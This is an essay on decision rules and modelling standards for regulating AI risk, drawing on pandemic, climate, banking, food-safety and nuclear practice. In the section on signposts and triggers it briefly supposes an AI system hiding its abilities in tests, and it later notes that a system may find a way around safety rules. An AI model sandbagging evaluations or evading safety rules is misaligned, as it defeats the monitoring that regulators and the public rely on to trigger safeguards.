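In the severe future, the ban is the best choice, at 50, so choosing no new rules has a regret of 150. Staged rules are never more than 10 worse than the best choice, so they have the smallest maximum regret.

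| Policy | Expected loss, optimistic official | Expected loss, worried official | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | **5.6** | 52 | 200 | 150 |
| Staged rules | 11.4 | **23** | 60 | **10** |
| Ban | 50 | 50 | **50** | 50 |

Expected loss depends on the probabilities that the officials disagree about. Minimax loss doesn't use probabilities, so it would lead to the ban even if the severe future had a one-in-a-million chance.

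The choice made under minimax regret can depend on an option that nobody wants. Suppose someone proposes a government takeover of all AI developers, which would cost 120 in the benign and moderate futures but only 5 in the severe one. An official using minimax regret would reject the takeover, but including it reduces the lowest possible cost in the severe future from 50 to 5. The largest regret from staged rules therefore rises from 10 to 55. The ban's largest regret is still 50, so the official would now choose the ban.

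The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise in which the official takes a weighted average of each policy's smallest and largest losses. In this example, the official would choose the ban if the weight on the smallest loss were below 20%, staged rules if it were between 20% and about 93%, and no new rules if it were higher. The weight reflects how optimistic the official wants to be and can't be estimated from data about AI.

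### What a model cannot decide

An official can take the losses in the table from a model, but choosing a decision rule requires a judgment about how much people should give up in likely futures to protect themselves in unlikely ones. Expected loss treats a certain loss of $2 billion as equal to a 1% chance of losing $200 billion. Someone could reasonably object if the larger loss includes deaths, which no later gain can reverse, or falls on people who would have benefited little from AI.

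The losses also contain value judgements. Somebody had to convert deaths, lost jobs and delayed medical treatments into dollars before adding them together.

Modellers can still help by calculating where the choice would change. In the example, no new rules has the lowest expected loss only if

3 × P(moderate) + 15 × P(severe) < 1

It can therefore be the best choice only if the chance of the severe future is about 7% or less, and the ban only if that chance is above 75%. Two officials who put the chance at 10% and 60% disagree a great deal about AI, but both should choose staged rules if they want the lowest expected loss.

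### Seventeen models of reopening

In one pandemic exercise, modellers could rank policies more easily than they could predict the policies' results. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, asked 16 teams to compare four ways of reopening non-essential workplaces in an imaginary US county of about 100,000 people. By 15 May 2020 the county had 180 reported Covid-19 cases and six deaths. The teams used 17 models to project the following six months under each policy, with schools closed throughout.

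| Workplace policy | Infections, median | Days closed, median |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed for six months | 8,527 | 184 |
| Reopen when new cases fall below 5% of their peak | about 16,400 | 129 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | about 26,000 | 96 |
| Reopen at once | 48,100 | 0 |

These figures combine all the models, weighting each team equally. The individual models' totals varied widely, but immediate reopening had the most infections in every model. The rankings for deaths and hospital admissions were also fairly consistent. The models differed more on which policies would lead to a second outbreak, partly because an outbreak was likely under every policy.

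The order of the policies reversed when they were ranked by days of closure. Shea and colleagues had thought that reopening once cases fell to 5% of their peak might protect health almost as well as staying closed, with fewer days shut. It did not, so an official would have to decide how many infections are as bad as a day of closure, even if all the teams agreed on every number in the table. Using the medians as rough totals, staying closed is the best of the four policies if a day of closure is as bad as 100 infections, the 5% rule is best at 200, and immediate reopening is best at 300.

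Some of the early disagreement between the models came from differing definitions. In the first round, the teams gave different answers for how many days workplaces would be closed if they stayed closed for the whole period, because some counted from an earlier date. Shea and colleagues then showed every team the anonymous results and held an independently facilitated discussion. After agreeing on a definition, every team gave the same figure in the second round. AI risk modellers could have the same problem if one team counts every attempted intrusion as an attack and another counts only those that do damage.

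The projections could also be partly checked against events. Shea and colleagues found 84 counties of similar size that had kept stay-at-home orders through the period. The median county reported 48 deaths, while the combined projection had a median of 73, with the middle half of its distribution between 12 and 228. This supports the projection for staying closed but does not test the ranking of policies, which would require similar counties that had followed the other policies. The results also came late for a county that had to decide on 15 May, since first-round projections were due a month later and the final ones in July.

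Officials could treat each model's ranking of policies as a vote and combine the votes. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* tested this on two outbreaks, and every voting rule chose the same interventions as ranking them by average projection. Adding noisy models made little difference, but adding biased ones could change the ranking.

Voting does not require assuming that the models' totals are comparable, but it ignores the size of the differences between policies. Suppose nine models project 100 deaths under policy A and 105 under policy B, while a tenth projects 10,000 under A and 200 under B. Policy A wins the vote by nine to one, although it averages 1,090 deaths across the models and B averages about 115. Because much of the concern about AI is about rare disasters, the tenth model could matter most to the decision.

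### What is worth finding out

The value of information is the worth of learning something that could change the choice. Shea and colleagues looked for an assumption that would reverse the ranking of the reopening policies and found no obvious one. They would have made such an assumption a top priority for research.

The worried official in the AI example would choose staged rules, with an expected loss of 23. If the official could find out in advance which future was coming, the choice would be no new rules in the benign future, staged rules in the moderate one and the ban in the severe one. The expected loss would be

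0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 16

Perfect knowledge is therefore worth $7 billion a year to this official. It could not be worth more than $10 billion a year to anyone, whatever probabilities they started with, because staged rules are never more than $10 billion a year worse than the best choice. The table of regrets can thus put an upper limit on the value of research even when people dispute the probabilities.

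Some alarming news would not change this decision. If new evidence raised the worried official's chance of the severe future from 20% to 40% and lowered the chances of the other two, staged rules would still be best. They would also still be best if a study showed that the severe future would cost 400 instead of 200 without new rules. A regulator with a limited research budget should first ask which findings would change its decision.

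### Testing policies in many futures

Three futures are too few for most real decisions. Robust decision making, a method for comparing policies across hundreds or thousands of them, came out of an argument at RAND, the American research organisation, about computer simulations of war. After Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982, a British task force took weeks to arrive, and in that time sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the outcome. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered how useful a model's insight could be if nobody trusted its predictions.

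Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a way to use such models without relying on their predictions. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025) describes the aim as making better decisions under deep uncertainty. Analysts start with the policies that people are proposing and run each one through a model many times with different assumptions. They look for the conditions under which each policy does badly, revise the policies and run them again. Officials may then be able to agree on a policy without first agreeing on the probabilities, as they would have to in an ordinary analysis.

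In an early application, Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes with subsidies for low-carbon technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs. They generated 1,611 futures that all matched the record from 1950 to 2000 but whose emissions differed by up to a factor of ten by the middle of this century. Policies that included a tax consistently did better than a subsidy alone or no action.

A tax alone did best if climate damage was small and new technology spread easily. Otherwise a tax combined with a subsidy did best. The combination did almost as well as the tax alone in the futures where the tax alone was better, whereas the tax alone did much worse than the combination in the others. A government could therefore have chosen the combination without first settling how harmful climate change would be.

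This method still depends on judgments of probability, because analysts have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. Some analysts judge a policy by the number of futures in which its regret stays below a limit. With a limit of 5 in the AI example, each policy passes in one future out of three. If the analysts add nine more versions of the benign future, the policy of no new rules passes in 10 out of 12 and looks like the robust choice. Counting all futures equally implicitly gives the benign future a probability of 83%.

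Analysts can make this judgement explicit by publishing the probabilities at which the choice would change, such as the 7% and 75% in the example. This makes the officials' task easier, since they only need to judge whether the probability of the severe future is above or below 7%. But forecasters of AI disasters disagree so widely that officials may be unable to judge even that.

Robust methods can also favour costly caution. By the optimistic official's probabilities, staged rules cost an average of $5.8 billion a year more than no new rules, and the ban costs $44.4 billion more. Staged rules may be worth that price because they cut the largest possible annual loss from $200 billion to $60 billion. The ban is much harder to defend, because compared with staged rules it costs an extra $40 billion in the benign future and saves only $10 billion in the severe one. The objection is therefore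 strongest against minimax loss, since analysts who look at regret across many futures also count the cost of unnecessary action.

The most serious weakness, in my judgement of the example's arithmetic, would be a missing future.

Suppose the analysts had forgotten a future in which advanced AI would help to end a pandemic, and the loss is 0 with no new rules, 40 with staged rules and 300 with a ban. Adding that future changes the minimax-loss choice from the ban to staged rules. Suppose instead that they had forgotten a sudden disaster in which the loss is 1,000 with no new rules, 900 with staged rules and 100 with a ban. Adding only that future changes the minimax-regret choice from staged rules to the ban. Robalino and Lempert used a computer to search for futures that would overturn their conclusion and found none, but such a search covers only the futures that the model can represent.

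### Signposts and triggers

Planners can prepare for some of what they fail to foresee by deciding in advance how they will change course. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) warn in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* that a fixed plan, even one designed to work in many futures, is likely to fail if the future differs from those its planners imagined. They propose instead a plan with a few immediate actions, a list of later ones and a monitoring system that shows when to switch.

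A signpost is something the planners monitor, such as sea level. A trigger is the signpost value at which they take an action they have already chosen. Haasnoot and colleagues also estimate each action's "sell-by date", when the action will stop meeting the plan's objectives. The date varies between scenarios and only has to be roughly right. For example, planners might expect an action to last about 50 years, and at least 40.

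They tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water. They defined success as 100 years without floods, with water shortages no more than about once a decade and no harm to nature. Their scenarios had the sea rising by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100 and the Dutch population, then 16 million, ending up between 12 and 24 million. They estimated that the existing policy would last about 30 years and that modest improvements would add about ten.

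After that, the government could raise the lake and its dikes, or keep the lake at its present level and install very large pumps. Choosing the pumps would rule out raising the lake to store more water for droughts, which an official who looked only at flooding might not notice. Planners using this method try to keep good options open for as long as possible.

Haasnoot and colleagues heavily simplified the case and offered it as an illustration. They also acknowledge that it is hard to prove any planning method works, because a country follows only one plan and nobody sees how another would have turned out.

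*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) applies similar ideas to AI in general terms. It recommends giving policymakers the resources to act early and scale up their response, changing rules quickly as conditions change, and setting risk thresholds that account for how complex systems behave. The capability thresholds that California requires large developers to publish are signposts, but they can also work as triggers if a developer commits to a specific safeguard once a system reaches one.

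AI could change much faster than sea levels, so regulators would have to set triggers that go off early. If AI-assisted attacks double every three months and a safeguard takes nine months to put in place, attacks will grow eightfold in the meantime. The trigger can then be no higher than one-eighth of the level the regulator considers intolerable.

The signpost also has to work. Staged rules limit the loss in the severe future to 60 only if they tighten in time. If an AI system hides its abilities in tests, or legislators refuse to act when the trigger is reached, the loss might be 150. The largest regret from staged rules would then be 100, and minimax regret would favour the ban. The case for staged rules therefore depends on monitoring and political commitment as well as on the risk from AI. The 1976 swine flu programme had no agreed trigger for stopping, and by the autumn there was little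 willingness to stop it.

### Reducing vulnerability first

Governments can also prepare for harm without first estimating how likely it is. *A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers* (2026) takes this approach. Three researchers wrote it with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. According to *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, they advise governments to reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread and keep the capacity to adapt as knowledge improves.

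Their case starts from the fact that officials often know more about what could go wrong than about how often it will. For instance, they may know that AI can help with certain hacking tasks, but not how much it will increase cyberattacks across an economy. Meanwhile, the share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, so a government that waits for better estimates may have more to protect by the time it gets them.

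In the hospital example from the start, attacks cost hospitals an expected $20 million a year without AI and $60 million with it. Suppose offline backups would halve the cost of each successful attack. They would save $10 million a year if AI made no difference and $30 million if it tripled the harm. If the backups cost $8 million a year, hospitals should buy them whichever estimate is right. Backups also help after a fire or an ordinary software failure, including failures that no AI risk model covers. This gives them an advantage over policies that work only in the futures analysts thought of.

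The approach has some political support. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wants the country to take a lead on addressing AI threats. Analysts at RAND add the economic argument that AI's value to a country depends on what is left of the benefits after accidents, misuse and wider disruption, so a country that manages those risks well could gain an advantage over its competitors.

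But probabilities matter again when the measures are expensive. If the backups cost $15 million a year, they are worth buying only if AI substantially increases the harm, so the hospitals have to estimate that increase after all. A government also cannot protect everything. To choose among hospital backups, stronger power grids and faster vaccine production, officials need at least a rough idea of which threats are more likely and how much each measure would help.

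Some harms are also hard to contain once they begin. An engineered virus could spread faster than health workers can vaccinate people, so a government that fears one may need to restrict access to dangerous AI capabilities as well as prepare its hospitals. Relying on resilience also means that if a developer releases a system that makes attacks easier, hospitals and taxpayers will pay for the extra defences unless the law makes the developer contribute.

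## Standards for AI risk models used by regulators

The EU and California require large AI developers to assess severe risks but mostly let them choose the method, so a regulator may receive estimates it cannot compare. Other fields have had the same problem, and epidemic forecasters, British officials, American bank supervisors, European food scientists and nuclear regulators have written standards for models that other people will act on. Nobody wrote these standards for AI catastrophes, but an AI regulator could borrow most of what it needs from them.

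### What the existing standards require

*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson et al., 2021) sets out a checklist called EPIFORGE. A committee of six drafted 20 items, and 46 modellers and users of models helped score their importance from 1 to 10. Items that averaged at least 8 stayed on the list. Forecasters who follow the checklist state in the title or abstract that the work is a forecast, justify how far ahead they forecast and, where possible, compare the forecast with a simple alternative. They also document their assumptions, including any about what governments will do.

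The checklist covers how to report a model, not how to build one, so a forecaster can complete every item and still have a bad model. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates* turned the checklist into a score for studies that map mosquito-borne disease, with up to two points for each of nine criteria, but even a study with all 18 points may be inaccurate.

The Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025) covers all kinds of analysis for the UK government. An "assurer" checks each piece of work and must be independent of the analyst who did it. The analyst keeps a log that describes each assumption, quantifies its effect and reliability, and records who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. Analysis can carry a "sunset date", after which nobody should use it. Departments should publish a list of their most important models at least once a year.

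American bank supervisors worry about "model risk", the losses that can follow when a bank relies on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators, recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the knowledge to find faults, the independence to be objective and the influence to get the faults fixed. It also recommends that banks state a model's purpose before building it, compare its output with what happens, and check whether several models share an assumption that could make them fail together.

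The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the EU on matters such as the safety of pesticides and new foods. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) requires EFSA's scientists to identify the sources of uncertainty in every assessment and describe their overall effect on the conclusion. The scientists must first define the question precisely enough that someone could, at least in principle, find the true answer. "Will this AI system cause serious cyber harm?" would be too vague to meet this standard, but "Will attacks that use this system cost European firms more than €1 billion in 2027?" would meet it.

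EFSA's scientists quantify as many sources of uncertainty as they can. For each of the others, EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis* requires them to explain where it arises, how it affects the assessment, why it is hard to quantify and what they assumed about it. They must avoid any word that suggests how large it is. This restriction is sensible because a scientist who can honestly call an uncertainty "minor" has already made a rough estimate and could give it as a range.

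Nuclear engineers combine two methods, as Touzet and colleagues describe. In the first, they choose a few severe accidents, such as a large break in a cooling pipe, and show that the plant would survive each one even if the most important safety system failed at the same time. The plant passes or fails regardless of how likely the accident is. In the second, they estimate probabilities at three levels: damage to the reactor core, release of radioactive material, and harm to people and the environment outside the plant. As a hypothetical example, if core damage happens once in 100,000 years of operation and the containment fails in one of ten such cases, a plant releases radioactive material once in a million years.

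| Standard | Current version | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| EPIFORGE | 2020 checklist, published in 2021 | Nobody, unless a journal requires it |
| AQuA Book | 2025, replacing the 2015 edition | UK government analysts, partly on a "comply or explain" basis |
| US bank guidance | April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011 | Nobody |
| EFSA's uncertainty guidance | 2018, with a 2019 companion on communication | EFSA's own scientists, in every assessment |
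| Nuclear design requirements | International Atomic Energy Agency standard, 2016 revision | Nuclear operators, where national regulators impose it |

A standard's wording can make it sound stricter than it is. In the AQuA Book, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks advice that analysts either follow or justify not following. But the book gets much of its authority from the UK Government's *GovS 010, Analysis*, a standard for all departments, which says only that officials "should" follow the book's detailed guidance.

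The American bank guidance is weaker still, because supervisors will not criticise a bank for ignoring it, although they can act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance's principles would suit most AI risk models, which are ordinary calculations with probabilities. They may not suit a model whose estimates come from AI-simulated experts, as SaferAI's do for most of its cyber scenarios.

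"Comply or explain" is probably the best starting point for AI. A strict standard could force developers to use methods that soon prove wrong, while a voluntary one would mostly attract developers who were already careful. Pollett and colleagues note that medical journals' mandatory checklists have demonstrably improved how researchers report their studies. This suggests that a binding standard would make AI risk estimates clearer, though not necessarily more accurate.

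### Pass-or-fail tests and probabilities

Touzet and colleagues surveyed how regulators use risk models in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. They found that national regulators often require risk modelling, usually under international standards, and that all five industries combine estimates of probability with pass-or-fail tests. An airliner, for instance, must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. Banks estimate the probability of large losses, and their regulators also test whether the banks would survive a fixed scenario such as a severe recession.

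The strictest case is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight and able to recover from flooding. Its officials certify a submarine only on verifiable evidence, such as measurements or tests, so they do not accept probabilistic risk assessments, which nobody can verify. Submarine engineers do use probabilities for new hazards, such as lithium-ion battery fires, but they use them to improve the design rather than to certify the submarine.

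Nobody can verify a probability of AI catastrophe either. The Navy's practice therefore supports using AI risk models to choose and improve safeguards, but gives little support for using them to certify that a system is safe.

Touzet and colleagues go further and argue that some AI harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, which would require proof that they cannot happen. None of the five industries has produced such proof. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant involved a combination of equipment failures and human errors that was hard to predict with the industry's pass-or-fail analysis.

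They also acknowledge that such proof is not available for current AI. Nobody can list all the credible accidents of a general-purpose system or stage a real loss of control to see what happens, and the system may find a way around a safety rule. They want more research on AI systems whose safety developers could prove. In the meantime, a regulator could set pass-or-fail tests for the safeguards around a system, such as whether staff can shut it down within a fixed time.

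### A specification in four parts

An AI regulator could combine these standards into one specification for any risk estimate a developer submits. The table shows the source of each item. Items marked "inferred" are not in the standards but are supported by past failures or by practice elsewhere.

| Part | What the developer must provide | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | A register with an owner for each assumption and its effect on the result | Government Analysis Function |
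| Assumptions | The evidence for each one and the developer's confidence in it | Jackson and colleagues |
| Assumptions | The result with each of the most influential assumptions changed | Inferred from Report 9 and IHME's first model |
| Ranges | What the range includes and what it omits | EFSA |
| Ranges | Results from rival model structures, shown separately | Jackson and colleagues for using several models; separate results inferred |
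| Ranges | Whether the total is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound | Jackson and colleagues |
| Ranges | The average harm in cases above the top of the range | Inferred from banking |
| Updates | Named update triggers | Jackson and colleagues |
| Updates | An expiry date | Government Analysis Function |
| Updates | A public log of changes | Government Analysis Function for the log; publication inferred |
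| Updates | The effect of new data, separate from the effect of new methods | Inferred from IHME's change of model in May 2020 |
| Use | A label: forecast, scenario or worst case | Pollett and colleagues for forecasts; the other labels inferred |
| Use | The decision that the estimate serves | Federal Reserve for a statement of purpose; the specific decision inferred |
| Use | Uses that the estimate cannot support | Government Analysis Function |

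The assumptions register is most useful when each entry gives both the developer's confidence in the assumption and its effect on the result. An assumption with weak evidence and a large effect is the first to investigate, while an equally weak one that barely changes the total can wait. Each entry's owner must answer outsiders' questions about it. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the most influential assumptions stay the same when different experts supply the numbers. If they do, the model is consistent, though it could still be wrong.

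Even an accurate 90% range for losses can leave out most of the expected harm. Suppose there is a 95% chance of losses that average $10 million and a 5% chance of losses that average $2 billion. The expected loss is 0.95 × $10 million + 0.05 × $2 billion, or about $110 million, and more than 90% of it comes from cases above the top of the range. Banks deal with this by calculating the average loss in the worst cases, which they call conditional value at risk. AI developers could report the same figure, although their estimates of the worst cases will be much less reliable than banks'.

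The regulator also needs to know whether its total is a lower or an upper bound on the risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that a lower bound may be enough to decide which safeguard to work on first, but showing that a risk is below a legal limit requires an upper bound.

**Updates.** An update trigger is an event named in advance that obliges modellers to revise a model. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop did not agree on how often modellers should update their risk models, but most thought that new evidence should prompt updates, not only a fixed schedule. Their examples of triggers included a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack, a new test result and the failure of a central assumption. A fixed annual review could leave a risk model out of date for ten months after a major AI release, or waste effort in a year when little had changed.

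A trigger for revising an estimate works only if somebody notices it. No single organisation will notice every trigger, because developers can see how people use their systems, while police and security firms may be the first to hear of an attack. An expiry date is useful because the estimate then lapses even if everyone has missed the event that should have changed it.

A label stating whether an estimate is an expected outcome or a case for planning would help journalists and ministers avoid the confusion that many people had over Report 9 and the swine flu worst case. Naming the decision that the estimate is meant to inform also limits later misuse. The Federal Reserve warns that a sound model becomes risky when people apply it to a purpose it was not built for, and recommends further analysis before they do. For example, an estimate that a developer made to compare two safeguards should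 not later serve as proof that the developer's product is safe.

### One line of a developer's report

Suppose a developer submits this line: "Our new system will add about $40 million a year to ransomware losses (90% range: $15 million to $90 million), which is an acceptable risk." The regulator is deciding whether to require identity checks for people who use the system's hacking tools. The checks would cost $30 million a year and prevent half of the added harm, so they are worth having only if that harm is above $60 million a year, which is more than the developer's estimate of $40 million.

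Under the specification, the developer would have to replace the line with something like this:

| Entry | Rewritten report |
|---|---|
| Label | Scenario: criminals have full access to the system and defenders do not improve |
| Decision served | Whether to require identity checks. The estimate cannot show that the system is safe overall |
| Result | $40 million a year, a central estimate for ransomware attacks on mid-sized firms only |
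| Calculation | 2,000 attempts × (7% success with AI − 5% without) × $1 million |
| Range | $15 million to $90 million, from success rates with AI of 5.75% to 9.5% |
| Above the range | In the worst 5% of runs, added harm averages $120 million |
| Omitted from the range | Any change in the number of attempts or the cost of each success |
| Most influential assumption | AI does not increase the number of attempts. Evidence: one insurer's survey. Confidence: low. Owner: head of threat research |
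| Effect of changing it | With 3,000 attempts, added harm is $110 million |
| Rival structure | $80 million, if the model separates well-defended firms from poorly defended ones |
| Update triggers | More than 2,500 attempts in a year; a documented attack that used the system; a more capable version |
| Expiry date | Six months after release |
| Latest change | New test results raised the success rate with AI from 6% to 7%, and the result from $20 million to $40 million. Method unchanged |

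The central estimate is still $40 million, but the case against identity checks now looks weak. The added harm is $80 million under the rival structure and $110 million if attempts rise by 50%, which is above the top of the original range. Both figures would justify the checks. The regulator also knows that it next needs to find out whether AI systems are drawing more criminals into ransomware.

The rewritten report no longer calls the risk acceptable. EFSA likewise has its scientists analyse the uncertainty and leaves the response to decision makers.

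### Who checks the estimate and who sees it

A developer could fill in every entry and still get the numbers wrong, so someone else has to check them. Some of the 22 experts at the workshop thought developers should produce at least a basic risk model of their own products, and outside evaluators should challenge or extend it with independent information. They also thought no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it. Jackson and colleagues suggest assigning evaluators at random, which would stop developers from choosing a lenient one.

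Evaluators can test parts of a model without waiting for a catastrophe. Suppose a model uses experts' estimate that an AI system raises novices' success rate at a hacking task from 10% to 20%. Researchers could run a trial in which some novices use the system and others work without it. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the trial's result with the estimate before entering the result into the model. If 40% of the novices with AI succeed, the estimate was too low, and the same experts may have set other estimates too low.

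Publishing a detailed risk model in full could help attackers, since it shows which steps of an attack are hardest and how much AI helps with each. The workshop's participants therefore favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the broad findings and trusted technical bodies see the detailed scenarios and numbers. They thought a model's structure would often be more useful to others than its exact inputs, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. In the ransomware example, the developer could publish the whole table while withholding its estimates for each step of the attack.

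A developer that finds a serious risk before it has a fix may keep quiet for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity. Participants suggested a safe harbour, which would legally protect those who disclose risks in good faith. It would have to be narrow, because reporting could become an easy way to avoid liability if the protection also covered a developer that reported a danger and then released the system unchanged. Participants also wanted an independent body to play a role for AI similar to NASA's in aviation. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System because airlines and others were reluctant to give information directly to their regulator.

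Some participants liked the idea of an AI equivalent of the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, which compares many independent models and gives governments an overall view. Such a body would help a regulator that receives conflicting estimates. But the IPCC works by consensus, so governments that prefer low estimates can press for cautious wording. Jackson and colleagues write that IPCC reports have tended to understate how fast the climate has changed. AI developers and the governments that host them would have similar reasons to push for low estimates.

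The IPCC's later full assessments have each taken five years or more, which would be far too slow for AI. A smaller expert body could work faster, but developers might not trust it with their data, and countries without a seat might ignore its findings. As one compromise, a small group could publish frequent comparisons of risk models, including minority views, while a larger group agrees on common definitions and methods.

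These proposals are the opinions of a small group, and nobody has tested them on AI. Several of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, which could benefit from rules that require risk models, so regulators should have its models checked as independently as any developer's.

### Cost, gaming, precision, secrecy and speed

The most practical objection is that documenting every input takes too long. CovidSim, the code behind Report 9, has 940 inputs, and writing a full entry for each would take months. The Government Analysis Function recommends matching the amount of checking to the complexity of the analysis and the damage an error could do. Three inputs explained at least half of the variation in CovidSim's projected deaths, so its modellers could have documented a few inputs fully and given the rest a line each. Benford and colleagues similarly let scientists study the main uncertainties in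 detail and judge the others together. Modellers may overlook an input that matters, which is a reason for evaluators to test a sample of the short entries.

A small developer might still struggle to afford these requirements. The regulator could require the full specification only for estimates that support a major decision, such as releasing a system with dangerous capabilities, and could pay for part of the independent review.

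Developers could also game the specification by choosing the assumptions that give the lowest total. A register makes this easier to catch, but only if an evaluator with enough expertise and influence reads it. Triggers are especially easy to game because a developer can set them at levels it never expects to reach, so the regulator should choose some of them. It should prefer outside events, such as a documented attack, to the developer's own test scores, because workshop participants worried about gaming and under-reporting of test results.

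The standards differ somewhat on precision. EFSA's *Uncertainty in scientific assessments* favours percentages because people interpret words such as "low" differently. Jackson and colleagues report doubts about detailed models whose inputs are mostly guesses, because the detail can make the results look more accurate than they are. *Mathematical modelling for pandemic preparedness in Canada* (Ogden, Acheson and colleagues, 2024) adds that complex models are more likely to contain unnoticed errors.

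A regulator can satisfy both sides by accepting rough numbers from simple models. EFSA's scientists can give a bound instead of a full set of probabilities, for example "at least a 90% chance that losses stay below $1 billion". Ogden and colleagues argue that even a very uncertain model may show whether an outbreak will be big or small, or whether one policy is better than another. A developer that can estimate a risk only to within a factor of ten should publish that range instead of calling the risk "moderate", which would hide the uncertainty.

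Some information has to stay secret. British departments can leave a model off their public lists to protect national security or commercial interests, for example, or because people might change their behaviour if they knew about it. But the AQuA Book advises them to record the reason and get a senior analyst to agree to it. Pollett and colleagues likewise let forecasters withhold their code if they explain why. An AI regulator could apply the same rule to each entry. The public version would give the reason, such as "withheld because it would help attackers", and an evaluator could check whether it is true.

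Banks often buy models from companies that will not reveal how the models work. The Federal Reserve still expects a bank to understand such a model's design and to keep comparing its output with actual outcomes. Commercial secrecy is therefore a weak excuse for giving regulators an AI risk estimate they cannot examine at all.

The last objection is that AI changes too quickly for such reviews. If a developer releases a new system every three months and a full review takes six, every review will describe an old product. EFSA partly solves this for products it assesses repeatedly. Its scientists agree on a standard procedure once, then check each new product only for uncertainties the procedure does not cover. The Government Analysis Function also advises assurers to concentrate on the data, inputs and version control when analysts rerun an existing model. An AI evaluator could review a model's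 structure in depth once a year and check only the new inputs and any unusual features at each release.

Sometimes a regulator must act before even a short review is complete. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may urgently need an unvalidated model, and recommends limiting its use or monitoring it more closely until it is validated. EFSA allows shorter reports in emergencies, when uncertainty is often greatest, but its scientists still have to describe that uncertainty. For AI, an unreviewed estimate could justify a temporary safeguard that expires within weeks unless the review supports it. If a developer wants to use an unreviewed estimate to remove a safeguard, the regulator can keep the safeguard in place until the review is done.
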